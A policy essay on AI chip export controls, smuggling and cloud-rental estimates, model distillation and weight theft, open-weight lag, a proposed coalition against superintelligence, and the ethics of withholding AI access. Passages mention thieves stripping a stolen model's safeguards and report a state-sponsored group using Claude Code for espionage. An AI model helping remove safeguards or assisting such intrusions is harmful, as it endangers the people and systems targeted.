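The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the share could have been as low as 1 percent or as high as 40.

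Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100s' worth of computing power smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Epoch made this estimate in two ways and combined the results. It first added up a dozen cases that prosecutors or journalists had described, which together involved chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total. Epoch lowered the figure because some allegations may be false, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplied the number of sellers inside China, where dealing in the restricted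 chips is legal, by the amount each was thought to sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

The two results are close but not fully independent, because some of the same cases appear in both. Epoch also acknowledges that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. It considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent, and an error in that rate could change the estimate by a factor of several.

The table compares Epoch's medians with two earlier estimates. Epoch converted all the figures to H100s. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used the CNAS estimate for 2024 and added his own for 2025.

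| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Zakaria | As CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, and that their total computing power tripled, partly because smugglers switched to newer models. Tighter controls probably contributed to the increase in smuggling. In April 2025 the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for sale in China, which gave its buyers another reason to go to smugglers.

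According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), American prosecutors had brought five cases against 14 defendants by December 2026. The largest case involves about $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. A Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November, and one of the company's co-founders has pleaded not guilty. In late September prosecutors charged the owner of a small Californian company with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people in a separate case.

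These cases show that people smuggle chips on a large scale, but not how much smuggling goes undetected. Enforcement has also been small compared with the trade. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, when BIS, the US export-control office, was spending about $55 million a year on enforcement.

Chip prices in China suggest that the controls still limit supply. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere recently sold there for a reported $2.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Buyers would not pay nearly five times the usual price if smugglers could meet demand.

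### Chips that China buys, rents and makes

The US government has approved more chips for China than smugglers are thought to have delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it received requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies and approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Most of the approved chips would each provide about as much computing power as an H100, since Nvidia's H200 does about as many operations a second.

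Few of these chips seem to have arrived. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the head of BIS told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals still make it harder to ask other countries to refuse sales. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as having alleged links to the Chinese military. The plan for H200 sales also included a 25 percent fee for the US government, so enforcing a ban would cost both the government and Nvidia money.

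Companies that rent chips abroad don't have to bring them across the border. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle for 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia.

In ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, analysts estimate that rented foreign machines provided about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and about a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. In April, before revising their model, they had put the share of total AI compute at more than a third. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range equivalent to 670,000 to 9 million H100s, which is too wide to guide policy.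 The cloud companies know who their customers are but don't publish the totals.

Rented compute is easier to cut off than smuggled chips. The title of the ChinaTalk article gives its estimate of what the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres could achieve if BIS enforces it. Nvidia has reportedly gone further by telling its cloud partners to reserve at least 51 percent of their services for non-Chinese companies, though it has not confirmed this. Chinese companies expected the restrictions. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, said that before BIS released the rule, some of them were trying to reserve capacity abroad and traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips.

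China's own chips are the part of its supply that no foreign government can stop directly. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese companies to have up to 3.5 million AI chips from domestic suppliers in 2026, about a million of them made abroad, against demand well above 5 million. It attributes 1.6 million of these to Huawei, while McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* puts Huawei's shipments at roughly 750,000. The figures may differ because one source counts processors and the other counts packages, since Huawei's leading chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two processors in one package.

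These chips are good enough to fill a very large data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates from satellite images that a site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 123,000 H100s and will reach 388,000 by late 2027, probably all from Huawei chips. However, CNAS found that of the 22 notable models with known hardware developed entirely in China by early 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

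A government that the United States refused to supply could not count on large shipments of chips from China while Chinese companies were more than a million chips short themselves. China might still send it a small shipment if it wanted that government's support.

### Copying a model

A developer can reproduce much of what a model does without its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Egan explains in the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that this can produce a comparable model for a fraction of the original computation. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that rival developers had trained on their models' outputs.

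People disagree about how much the rivals gained. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1. R1 performed about as well, and many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's knowledge. Egan mentions distillation and conversations at Silicon Valley parties as possible routes. DeepSeek also developed new training methods of its own. A developer that starts later saves money even if it copies nothing, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Starting four months later therefore reduces the computation needed by roughly 30 percent.

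A model trained on another model's answers may match the original on common tests and still do worse on unusual problems, and its developer needs chips to train and run it. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in attributing a rival's success to copying. But if copying helps a lot, hosted access is less safe for a supplier than it first appears, because closing a member's account doesn't recover a model that someone has already trained on the output. A member with good access could also copy the model for a country outside the agreement.

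Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including any abilities the developer had restricted to trusted users. The thief does not have to train anything and can try to remove the model's safeguards. Researchers can estimate chip smuggling from missing servers and sellers' advertisements, but the theft of a file may leave no such evidence, so a supplier could believe for a long time after the theft that it was still keeping the technology from those it had excluded.

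A stolen model does not improve unless the thief can develop it further, so a country using one to compete commercially would fall behind again as newer models appeared. It would also need enough chips to serve its users. Neither limit protects much against a government that wants the model for a single dangerous project.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most non-members would not need to steal a model, because they could download an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute placed two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

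A lag of this kind is the time an open model takes to match a closed one. It therefore limits how old the models a supplier offers its members can be. If they are more than about four months behind the best, a country may be able to download an equally good open model without accepting any conditions.

If progress speeds up, a four-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability. A comparison that leaves out models with restricted release, such as Mythos 5, also understates the lag. And the lag depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. A Chinese company might stop once its best model became valuable enough to sell, or its government might tell it to stop. Countries that had relied on open models would then have only the ones already released.

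The leaks described above also affect the lag. According to ChinaTalk, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. If so, the lag in 2026 was shorter partly because the chip controls were working poorly, and better enforcement could lengthen it.

### What a few months mean to different users

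A Danish hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records could probably manage with a model four months behind the best. The hospital might spend longer than that testing a new model before letting staff use it. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no foreign government could switch the model off. It would have to pay for the machines and staff to maintain them, and changing models would be disruptive. But exclusion would mainly mean bearing that expense, so the threat of it would give Denmark only a modest reason to change its policy.

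A hospital's security team, by contrast, can be at risk if its model is even slightly behind an attacker's. An Economist article, republished in The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, imagines an attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If the newer version finds just one more flaw, the attacker can get in. Being nearly as good on average doesn't make up for this, because the defender has to repair every serious flaw while the attacker needs only one.

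The same lag protects members from attackers outside the agreement. If outsiders are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, members have about that long to find and repair flaws before outsiders' models can find them. Repairs to widely used software also protect non-members, if whoever finds the flaws reports them. But a government that uses its own advanced model to find a flaw might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it.

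For a state seeking a dangerous capability, being behind hardly matters once its model is good enough. Suppose a closed model first becomes able to help design a dangerous pathogen in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in May. From May, the state can use the open-weight model, however much better the closed models become, and closing its accounts would not take the capability away. The four months are useful only if other governments use them for defenses such as vaccines or screening of orders for genetic material.

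### Does exclusion buy enough to matter?

Those who doubt that exclusion works can accept that the United States is ahead, but they argue that a lead of a few months is too small to make a government give up something important, and that using the lead as a threat shortens it. Egan, who wants the United States to keep strict controls on China, warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage a rival supply chain. The Chinese government has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single state fund, and every restricted sale leaves a customer for the companies that fund supports. The Economist says Washington should avoid giving other countries a reason to join forces with China.

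Nuclear history offers some support for this view. The United States stopped helping Britain's weapons programme after the Second World War. This delayed Britain but did not stop it from developing its own technology, and the United States then resumed sharing in the 1950s.

However, the controls did not create China's wish for its own chips, and Chinese companies still prefer American ones when they can get them. Tom's Hardware reports that they have ordered more than 6 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at least twice what Nvidia could make in 2027. Demand on that scale suggests that the Chinese alternative is still much worse for many uses. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips.

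The opposing view is that a model's weights matter less than the chips needed to run it. Even if anyone can download the model, few countries have many chips. The Economist puts American computing power at perhaps 15 times Europe's. The main American cloud companies hold about 80 percent of the advanced AI compute sold since 2022, according to the blog post on Chinese rentals, which calculates the share from Epoch's data. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch also estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 but only 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China had about 9 percent of the world's compute.

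Suppose one server with eight chips can run an open-weight model for 500 people. A hospital with 1,000 staff needs two servers, which it could probably buy even if its country were under export controls. A government that wants the same service for a million public employees needs 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, and the number rises quickly if the model works unattended for hours on each task. An order of that size is much easier for a supplier to notice and refuse than the hospital's.

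Compute also helps a leader stay ahead. Egan argues that the country with the most compute can train better models, serve them to more people and run more of the experiments that make the next models cheaper to train. Outsiders could then stay four months behind for years. That would not matter to the hospital, but it would matter to an army or to companies competing to sell AI.

Each argument is persuasive for a different kind of user. Losing access to hosted models puts little pressure on a country that needs AI for ordinary work and can run it on a few thousand chips. It puts more pressure on a government that wants AI throughout its economy or hopes to build a frontier model, particularly if chips and cloud computing are withheld too. An access scheme that relied on closing accounts would therefore be weaker than one that also controlled compute. Controlling compute would require cooperation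 from the other countries in the chip supply chain, and from cloud companies that earn money from the customers being excluded.

### Could a coalition hold without every country?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, argues that a coalition could succeed without every country if it controlled the chips. Non-members could not buy advanced chips or rent the coalition's machines. Their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and the coalition would control the supply chain needed to replace them. Over time, the coalition would have fewer places to monitor.

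Under the plan, members would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. They would pay former AI developers to do safer work so that other governments could not hire them cheaply. Countries that joined could use the coalition's machines for beneficial purposes, while those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services.

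The coalition would have to include China. This would remove many of the leaks described above, since most of the smuggled chips, rented machines and alternative suppliers would belong to a member. But we can learn little from the American experience since 2022 about whether such a coalition would work, because the United States has been trying to exclude China. The MIRI team expects trade and access to AI to persuade countries with many chips to join, but China needs that access less each year as its own industry grows.

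The team concedes other weaknesses. Members would have to pay to monitor outsiders, and the expense would be highest at the start, when there were few members to share it. A few researchers moving to a non-member could greatly help its programme. Companies outside the agreement would avoid the expense of following its rules, which would give companies inside it a reason to lobby against membership. A member that suspected an outsider was getting close to superintelligence might abandon the agreement and race, especially if it doubted that the other members could stop the outsider's project.

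Better training methods are a more basic problem, because they reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. In the earlier calculation, about 3,200 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the computation needed for the same result kept halving every eight months, about 400 would be enough after two years and 50 after four. Inspectors would have trouble finding so few chips. The MIRI team replies that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Training methods would probably improve more slowly under the agreement, because members would ban much of the research and outsiders would lack the machines for large experiments. Nobody knows how much more slowly, and the team itself warns that the agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

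The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can respond to a country that pursues a forbidden technology. But North Korea kept its bomb despite sanctions, and the rest of the world has lived with that failure for 20 years. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as the team fears, the coalition would have to prevent every such failure.

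## Do countries and firms deserve access whatever their governments do?

Supporters of equal access believe that people and firms should be able to obtain AI whatever the standing of their governments. But access can mean different things. A clinic that wants a chatbot to summarise its records is asking for much less than a bank that wants the newest model to search its software for flaws, and a government that wants 10,000 chips to train its own model is asking for more still. An argument for granting the clinic's request may not justify granting the government's.

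| Equal access to | Who might claim it | Obstacles even without political conditions | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI services | A clinic or school | Price, language, poor internet connections | Fraud and routine surveillance |
| Frontier models | A bank or a cyber-defence agency | Price and limited releases | Serious cyberattacks or help with weapons |
| The means of building models | A government or a well-funded company | The expense of chips, electricity and skilled staff | A new frontier developer that follows no safety rules |

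Equal access can mean that no supplier turns people away because of their government, or that somebody also makes sure they can afford the product. The difference matters most in poor countries. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* calculated that a year of OpenAI's top subscription, at $200 a month, would cost more than the average annual income in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan or Haiti. Computing power is even more unevenly spread. The United States, China and the European Union host more than half of the world's most powerful data centres, according to the NZ Herald. Removing every political condition would not close these gaps.

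### People who did not choose the policy

One argument for equal access concerns people who have no influence over what their government does:

1. People need medicine, education and an income, and AI increasingly helps to provide them.
2. Nobody should lose these things because of a decision they did not make and could not have prevented.
3. Most people cannot decide whether their government joins an AI agreement or keeps its rules.
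4. Suppliers should therefore not cut people off from AI to punish or persuade their government.

The American philosopher Joy Gordon has made a similar argument about economic sanctions since the 1990s. In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine*, she compares them to a siege. When food runs short in a besieged city, the army and the rulers take what there is, and the very young, the old and the sick die first. The attacker harms the people with the least influence in the hope of swaying the city's leaders. An army that bombs an ammunition factory can say it did not want to kill the people living nearby. Gordon thinks a besieging army has no such excuse, because a siege works by making civilians suffer.

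Research on mortality supports her claim about who suffers. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) estimated that sanctions imposed by individual countries or blocs, without the United Nations, are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a plausible range of 368,000 to 761,000. Death rates rose by about 9 percent among children under five and about 2 percent among people aged 60 to 80. Sanctioned countries often also have wars and bad governments. The researchers used methods designed to separate the effects of these causes from those of sanctions, but such methods can fail. Two of the three researchers work at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, which called the toll "immoral and indefensible" in a statement published with the results.

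Aid cuts are closer to conditional access, because a donor withdraws something it had been providing. A 2025 study led by Stanford researchers found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can cancel 64 percent of a poor country's progress in reducing deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, and 26 percent of its progress in reducing deaths of children under five.

These numbers cannot be applied directly to AI. Sanctions kill by reducing supplies of food, fuel and medicine and the money that governments spend on clinics. Few hospitals or power grids depended on frontier AI in 2026, so losing it would have done far less damage. The harm also depends on what people have left. Gordon points out that taking $1,000 from a household with an income of $80,000 is a nuisance, but taking it from a poor family may leave them without heating for the winter. A Danish hospital that lost its AI model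 could have staff write the summaries again, but a rural clinic that used AI because it had no doctor might have no substitute.

### When can innocent people be made to bear a loss?

The philosopher Cécile Fabre defends some sanctions, though she accepts that they harm innocent people. Her book *Economic Statecraft* (2018) treats sanctions and conditional aid as possible ways to enforce human rights. According to Hecht's (2020) review of the book, Fabre gives three reasons. First, people whose trade contributes to human rights violations have no right to that trade. Second, others may owe help to the victims, which can include accepting some loss themselves. Third, even someone who owes nothing may have to suffer a loss if it prevents a much greater wrong.

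On this view, a supplier could close a whole country's accounts if that was the only way to stop its government from building a model that might cause a pandemic. Several months without AI would be a small loss compared with a pandemic, even for people who had no part in the project.

Fabre limits this permission to measures that are necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to work, as Barry explains in a review of *Economic Statecraft*. Governments often can't tell in advance whether sanctions will meet these tests. Fabre thinks they should then usually hold back, because doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. She favours narrow measures against people when there is strong evidence that they contribute significantly to abuses.

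Barry doubts that holding back is always the cautious choice. A government that lets its companies trade with an abusive regime recognises the regime as the owner of what it sells, which helps keep the regime in power. The point applies even more directly to hosted AI, because a supplier whose computers analyse a ministry's files on its opponents is taking part in the abuse.

Gordon and her critics also disagree about whether sanctions can be narrow. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply to her essay *A Peaceful Silent Deadly Remedy* (1999), attributes the failures of sanctions to poor design, not to sanctions as such. *Economic sanctions and just war theory* (2024) concludes that sanctions on particular individuals, or on goods used in human rights violations, can be proportionate and spare the innocent, but finds too little evidence to say whether they work.

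Gordon (2025), in her *Introduction* to a collection of studies on sanctions, replies that supposedly narrow sanctions still cut countries off from banks, shipping and fuel. Exemptions for civilians often fail too. Under the UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, officials would let the country buy a water treatment plant and then block the generator needed to run it, because the army might use the generator. They kept other humanitarian goods "on hold" for months or years without formally refusing them.

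An exemption for hospitals in an AI scheme could fail in the same way. A supplier might keep a hospital's account open but refuse the cloud storage or replacement servers the hospital needs to use it, because a weapons laboratory could also use them. Companies can add to the problem. An aid worker in Syria told Think Global Health that banks examine a $50 transfer as closely as one of $1 million. The worker's organisation had spent an extra $100,000 a year getting blocked payments released. An exemption would therefore have to cover everything an essential service needs and protect the companies that supply it from punishment.

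The people affected can also consent. Gordon treats South Africa under apartheid as an exception because many of the black South Africans who would suffer most from sanctions openly supported them. A supplier that wants to cut off a repressive country's access to AI could look for similar support from the country's opposition and civic groups. Where people can't speak freely, though, the supplier would have trouble finding out what they want.

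### The right to share in science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". AI is one of those applications. If states must let people enjoy them without discrimination, a state that denies people AI because of their nationality violates this right unless it can justify the restriction.

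The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets the right in *General comment No. 25* (2020). It says states must not discriminate on grounds including national origin. Any restriction must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and respect the core of the right. It must also be proportionate, and if several measures would work, the state must choose the least restrictive. There is also a strong presumption against moving backwards, for instance by reducing international scientific collaboration. This suggests that a state needs better reasons for withdrawing access than for not granting it in the first place.

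The nationality order of June 2026 would probably have failed these tests. Experts disputed its legal basis, and a jailbreak that worked for foreigners would have worked for Americans too. The government also had a less restrictive option, since it later settled for promises about testing and reporting.

However, the United States signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind the most important supplier. China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have ratified it, and all four have companies in the chip supply chain. The committee says states must ensure that the multinational companies they control also respect this right abroad. But its comments are not binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, and the right itself remains neglected.

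A more basic objection is that a right to benefit from science doesn't have to include a right to its most dangerous products. A patient may have a claim to a vaccine, but not to the laboratory's stock of the virus. The committee says that states should share the benefits of science "with due incentives and regulations". It also wants them to make agreements against dangerous technologies, including autonomous weapons that use AI, and to act before they have scientific certainty if a technology could cause serious and irreversible harm. *A Duty to Protect from Science* describes a tension between a state's obligation to prevent foreseeable harm from research and its obligation not to regulate so much that people can't share in the benefits.

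Defenders of the right can accept this but still require the state to explain why a particular model is too dangerous. Otherwise officials could call any useful technology dangerous. The danger would be hard to explain for a model that summarises patient records and much easier for one that can design pathogens. The most urgent duties on the committee's list include ensuring access to the applications of science that people's health depends on, a duty that fits ordinary services better than frontier models.

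The right also gives some support to countries that want to build AI. The committee objects to advising poor states to concentrate on applied science, because that focus widens the gap in knowledge and power. It wants rich states to help with education, research and training. This is a reason to train engineers and share a university cluster, but it falls well short of a claim to enough chips for a frontier model, which most rich countries also lack.

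### Who has the authority to set the conditions?

Some critics object to how governments make the rules, whatever the rules require. They hold that a rule has authority over people only if those people had some say in it or could reasonably accept it. American officials decide who may buy advanced chips, and foreigners have no vote and often no hearing. The critics conclude that the United States has no right to be obeyed abroad, even though it has the power to enforce these rules there.

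The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* connects this complaint to the work of three philosophers. Aaron James argues that trade should bring fair gains to all who take part. Strict patent rules, for example, may be fair between rich countries but still hold poor ones back. Laura Valentini thinks people who live under a coercive economic system are entitled to a justification they could accept. Charles Beitz argues that countries whose economies depend on one another have to share essential resources fairly. The article suggests that chips and models are becoming such a resource.

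One objection is that sellers don't need their customers' permission to refuse a sale. A pharmacist, for example, may refuse to sell poison without giving buyers a say in the policy. In *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability*, part of Gordon's 2025 collection, the lawyer Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont notes that states can also generally choose their trading partners under international law, although there are limits on using economic pressure to interfere in another state's affairs.

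But the United States does more than refuse sales, because its November 2026 chip rule also limits which customers a foreign data centre may serve with chips the centre already owns. Fabre would allow rules of this kind if they protected basic human rights, which she thinks can outweigh a state's claim to run its own affairs. A rule meant to stop an engineered pandemic might qualify, but she offers no such defence of a rule that protects an American company's market share. Officials often have both aims, and a foreign government can't easily tell which one decided a particular case.

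The countries that impose sanctions also tend to be much more powerful than their targets. Gordon reports that in 80 percent of cases over the past century, the sanctioning country's economy was at least ten times larger than the target's, and in half of the cases it was more than 100 times larger. Sanctions are therefore the smallest threat to the states that could do the most harm.

Fabre doesn't think double standards always disqualify a government from criticising others. A supplier could be right that a foreign laboratory is dangerous even if its own laboratories are no safer. But the foreign government would have good reason to ask for an outside inspection of both sides' laboratories.

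The Cairo Review asks supplier states to limit controls to truly strategic technologies and to check whether the controls work, but it does not demand unrestricted access. Countries could get a say in the rules through a seat on the body that writes them, published reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal. These measures would not entitle countries to any chips, but they would make a refusal easier to accept.

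### When does a condition become coercion?

Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk has said that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and the Cairo Review cites reports that the United States used this dependence in negotiations. A country that depended on foreign AI to run its hospitals and tax office could be in a similar position.

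A government can freely refuse a condition only if it could manage without what the supplier offers. A deal it accepted willingly can therefore become coercive as its public services come to depend on the supplier's AI, even if neither side breaks the original terms.

Fabre's defence of conditional aid partly answers this question. In her view, people in severe need have a claim to help, and their government only holds the aid on their behalf, so donors take nothing from those people by requiring the government to spend the money on them. If the government would otherwise use the money to oppress them, donors may be obliged to set conditions or deliver the help some other way. Fabre also warns against assuming that a government which rejects a condition speaks for the country, because the objection may come from a powerful group that benefits from the abuse the condition is meant to stop.

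This reasoning supports some conditions much better than others. If a supplier forbids a ministry to use its model to track journalists, the condition protects the citizens whose welfare justifies the aid. A supplier that demands the government's vote at the United Nations is using those citizens' needs to get something for itself. Fabre also admits that donors have often been arrogant and have made mistakes by ignoring local knowledge. She wants donors to defer to recipients when people reasonably disagree about which policy would work best. Barry is not sure this fits the rest of Fabre's theory.

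How much the supplier may ask for also depends on whether it owes the access. Hecht explains that, for Fabre, what rich countries owe to people in severe need already belongs to those people, so the donor may not set whatever terms it likes. A poor country's clinics may have this sort of claim to basic AI services if the services make a real difference to health. A rich country that wants the latest model to increase its exports has a claim based on fair trade instead, so a supplier can ask it for more in return.

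Restrictions can also lead countries to depend on a rival of the supplier that imposed them. CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that American controls aimed at China could hinder developing countries that want to build their own AI systems and push them to get the technology from China.

### Defensive tools for the countries least able to cope

Countries with weak institutions may be hit hardest by powerful AI, even if they have no such AI themselves. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues list weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology among the reasons. A rich country can replace a hospital's computers after a cyberattack and send specialists to help, but a poor one may lack both the money and the specialists. If defensive tools should go first to the people who would suffer most without them,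 these countries should be among the first to get them.

Suppliers are likely to do the opposite. The Economist article in The Straits Times predicts a hierarchy like the one for fighter aircraft, in which the United States kept the F-22 for itself and sold allies the F-35. In AI, it might keep the best capabilities, offer the next best to its allies and sell everyone else a model with reduced abilities, so the countries with the fewest specialists would also have the weakest tools.

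A ban that treats everyone alike can have a similar effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* discusses the arms embargo that the United Nations placed on all of Yugoslavia in 1991. The embargo deprived Bosnian Muslims of the means to defend themselves because, unlike Serb forces, they had no access to the old Yugoslav army's weapons. If criminals can use stolen or open-weight models, a ban on supplying AI to a country may mostly deprive the hospitals and banks that obey it of tools to defend themselves.

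A model that finds software flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker. A weak institution may fail to protect its account, and a corrupt official may sell access to it. Publishing the weights would make this worse. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* examines proposals to use open models so that African countries can take part in AI safety work. But *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* argues that most developing countries lack the institutions to adapt to powerful, insecure AI by 2030, and that careless releases could hurt them most. Weak institutions are therefore a reason both to help a country defend itself and to avoid releasing dangerous models on the assumption that everyone can cope.

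A supplier can avoid part of this conflict by sharing what the model finds instead of the model. It could scan a Kenyan hospital's software, report the flaws and send fixes. The hospital would get most of the protection, and nobody there would need an account that could be used to attack someone else. But the hospital would still depend on the supplier to keep scanning, and it would have to let a foreign company inspect its systems.

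### Should a firm answer for its government?

Companies have a narrower argument than whole populations do, because a supplier can examine what each of them has done:

1. A firm should lose access only because of its own conduct or a danger that it poses.
2. The nationality of its owners and staff is neither conduct nor a danger.
3. A supplier should therefore judge each firm separately, wherever it comes from.

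Many people would dispute the second step, because a government can take control of what a firm holds. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An honest Chinese medical company could still have to give the security services access to its chips. Its nationality would then be evidence of danger, even if the firm had done nothing wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should deny chips, cloud access and software to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whatever the buyer intends.

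This danger is more serious if the firm has chips or model weights than if it uses a hosted service. For a hosted service, checking the firm's own record may be enough, because the supplier can close an account that officials have taken over. The supplier can't recover chips or weights, so for those it would also want to know whether the firm could refuse its government's demands and whether a court would support the firm.

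Rules based on nationality or location can also exclude honest firms and still miss their intended targets. Anthropic was already refusing to serve users in China, including law-abiding companies, when it disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign that had about 30 targets and breached roughly four.

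The US government, like China's, puts pressure on its companies, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed. A foreign customer could reasonably ask whether an American supplier could refuse an order from its own government. If a government's power to commandeer a company's technology is a reason for distrust, it applies to suppliers as well as buyers.

### Repression and the loss of leverage

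Repression used to require many people. A government that wanted to read its citizens' letters had to employ readers, who might refuse or warn the targets. An AI model can go through millions of messages without either risk. A supplier that knowingly provides the model for this purpose contributes to the abuse. Fabre holds that people have a duty not to provide resources to those who will use them to violate human rights, and giving every government equal access would violate that duty.

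Supporters of equal access for people could reply that the supplier should refuse the secret police and keep serving everyone else. This is reasonable, but a ministry can open ordinary accounts under another name. Cutting off the whole country may not help its citizens either. Gordon cites studies by Dursun Peksen and others that found sanctions tend to increase repression and weaken independent media and civic groups. Peksen found that both targeted and broad sanctions damage civic groups. These studies are about economic sanctions, and refusing to sell a surveillance system is unlikely to impoverish anyone. They are a better guide to what might happen if a supplier closed everybody's accounts, including those of journalists and opposition groups.

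The other main objection to unconditional supply is that it gives governments no reason to keep safety rules. In the earlier example, access was worth 10 units a year to a country, and compliance reduced that by 3. If the supplier provided everything unconditionally, the country would get 10 units outside the agreement and only 7 inside it, so it would not join.

The supplier could still offer ordinary AI services to every country without conditions and reserve frontier models and chips for members. Suppose this raises the country's outside option from 2 units to 4. Its surplus from joining then falls from 5 to 3, and the exclusion needed to deter cheating rises from 1.2 years to 2. The supplier loses some leverage, but it can truthfully promise that no clinic will lose its ordinary services because of what a government does. If open-weight models already give the country services worth 4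 units, the supplier loses no leverage by making this promise.

Adan and colleagues also combine wider access with limits. Their framework has three parts: redistributing the economic gains from AI, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. In practice, the hardest question would be which models to restrict, since a frontier model may be an ordinary service a year later.

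### What governments say about equal access

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the United States supported. It calls on countries to help developing nations build their AI capacity and to promote a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. It covers only non-military AI and is not binding. Much of it is about closing gaps in skills and infrastructure, and governments can endorse that goal without agreeing to supply a particular model.

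China has gone further in its own statements. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China wants the organisation so that it can write the rules itself, get more technology and slow the United States down. China does gain from equal access, as the largest country that American controls exclude. That is a reason to examine its motives, but the argument could be sound even if China makes it for selfish reasons.

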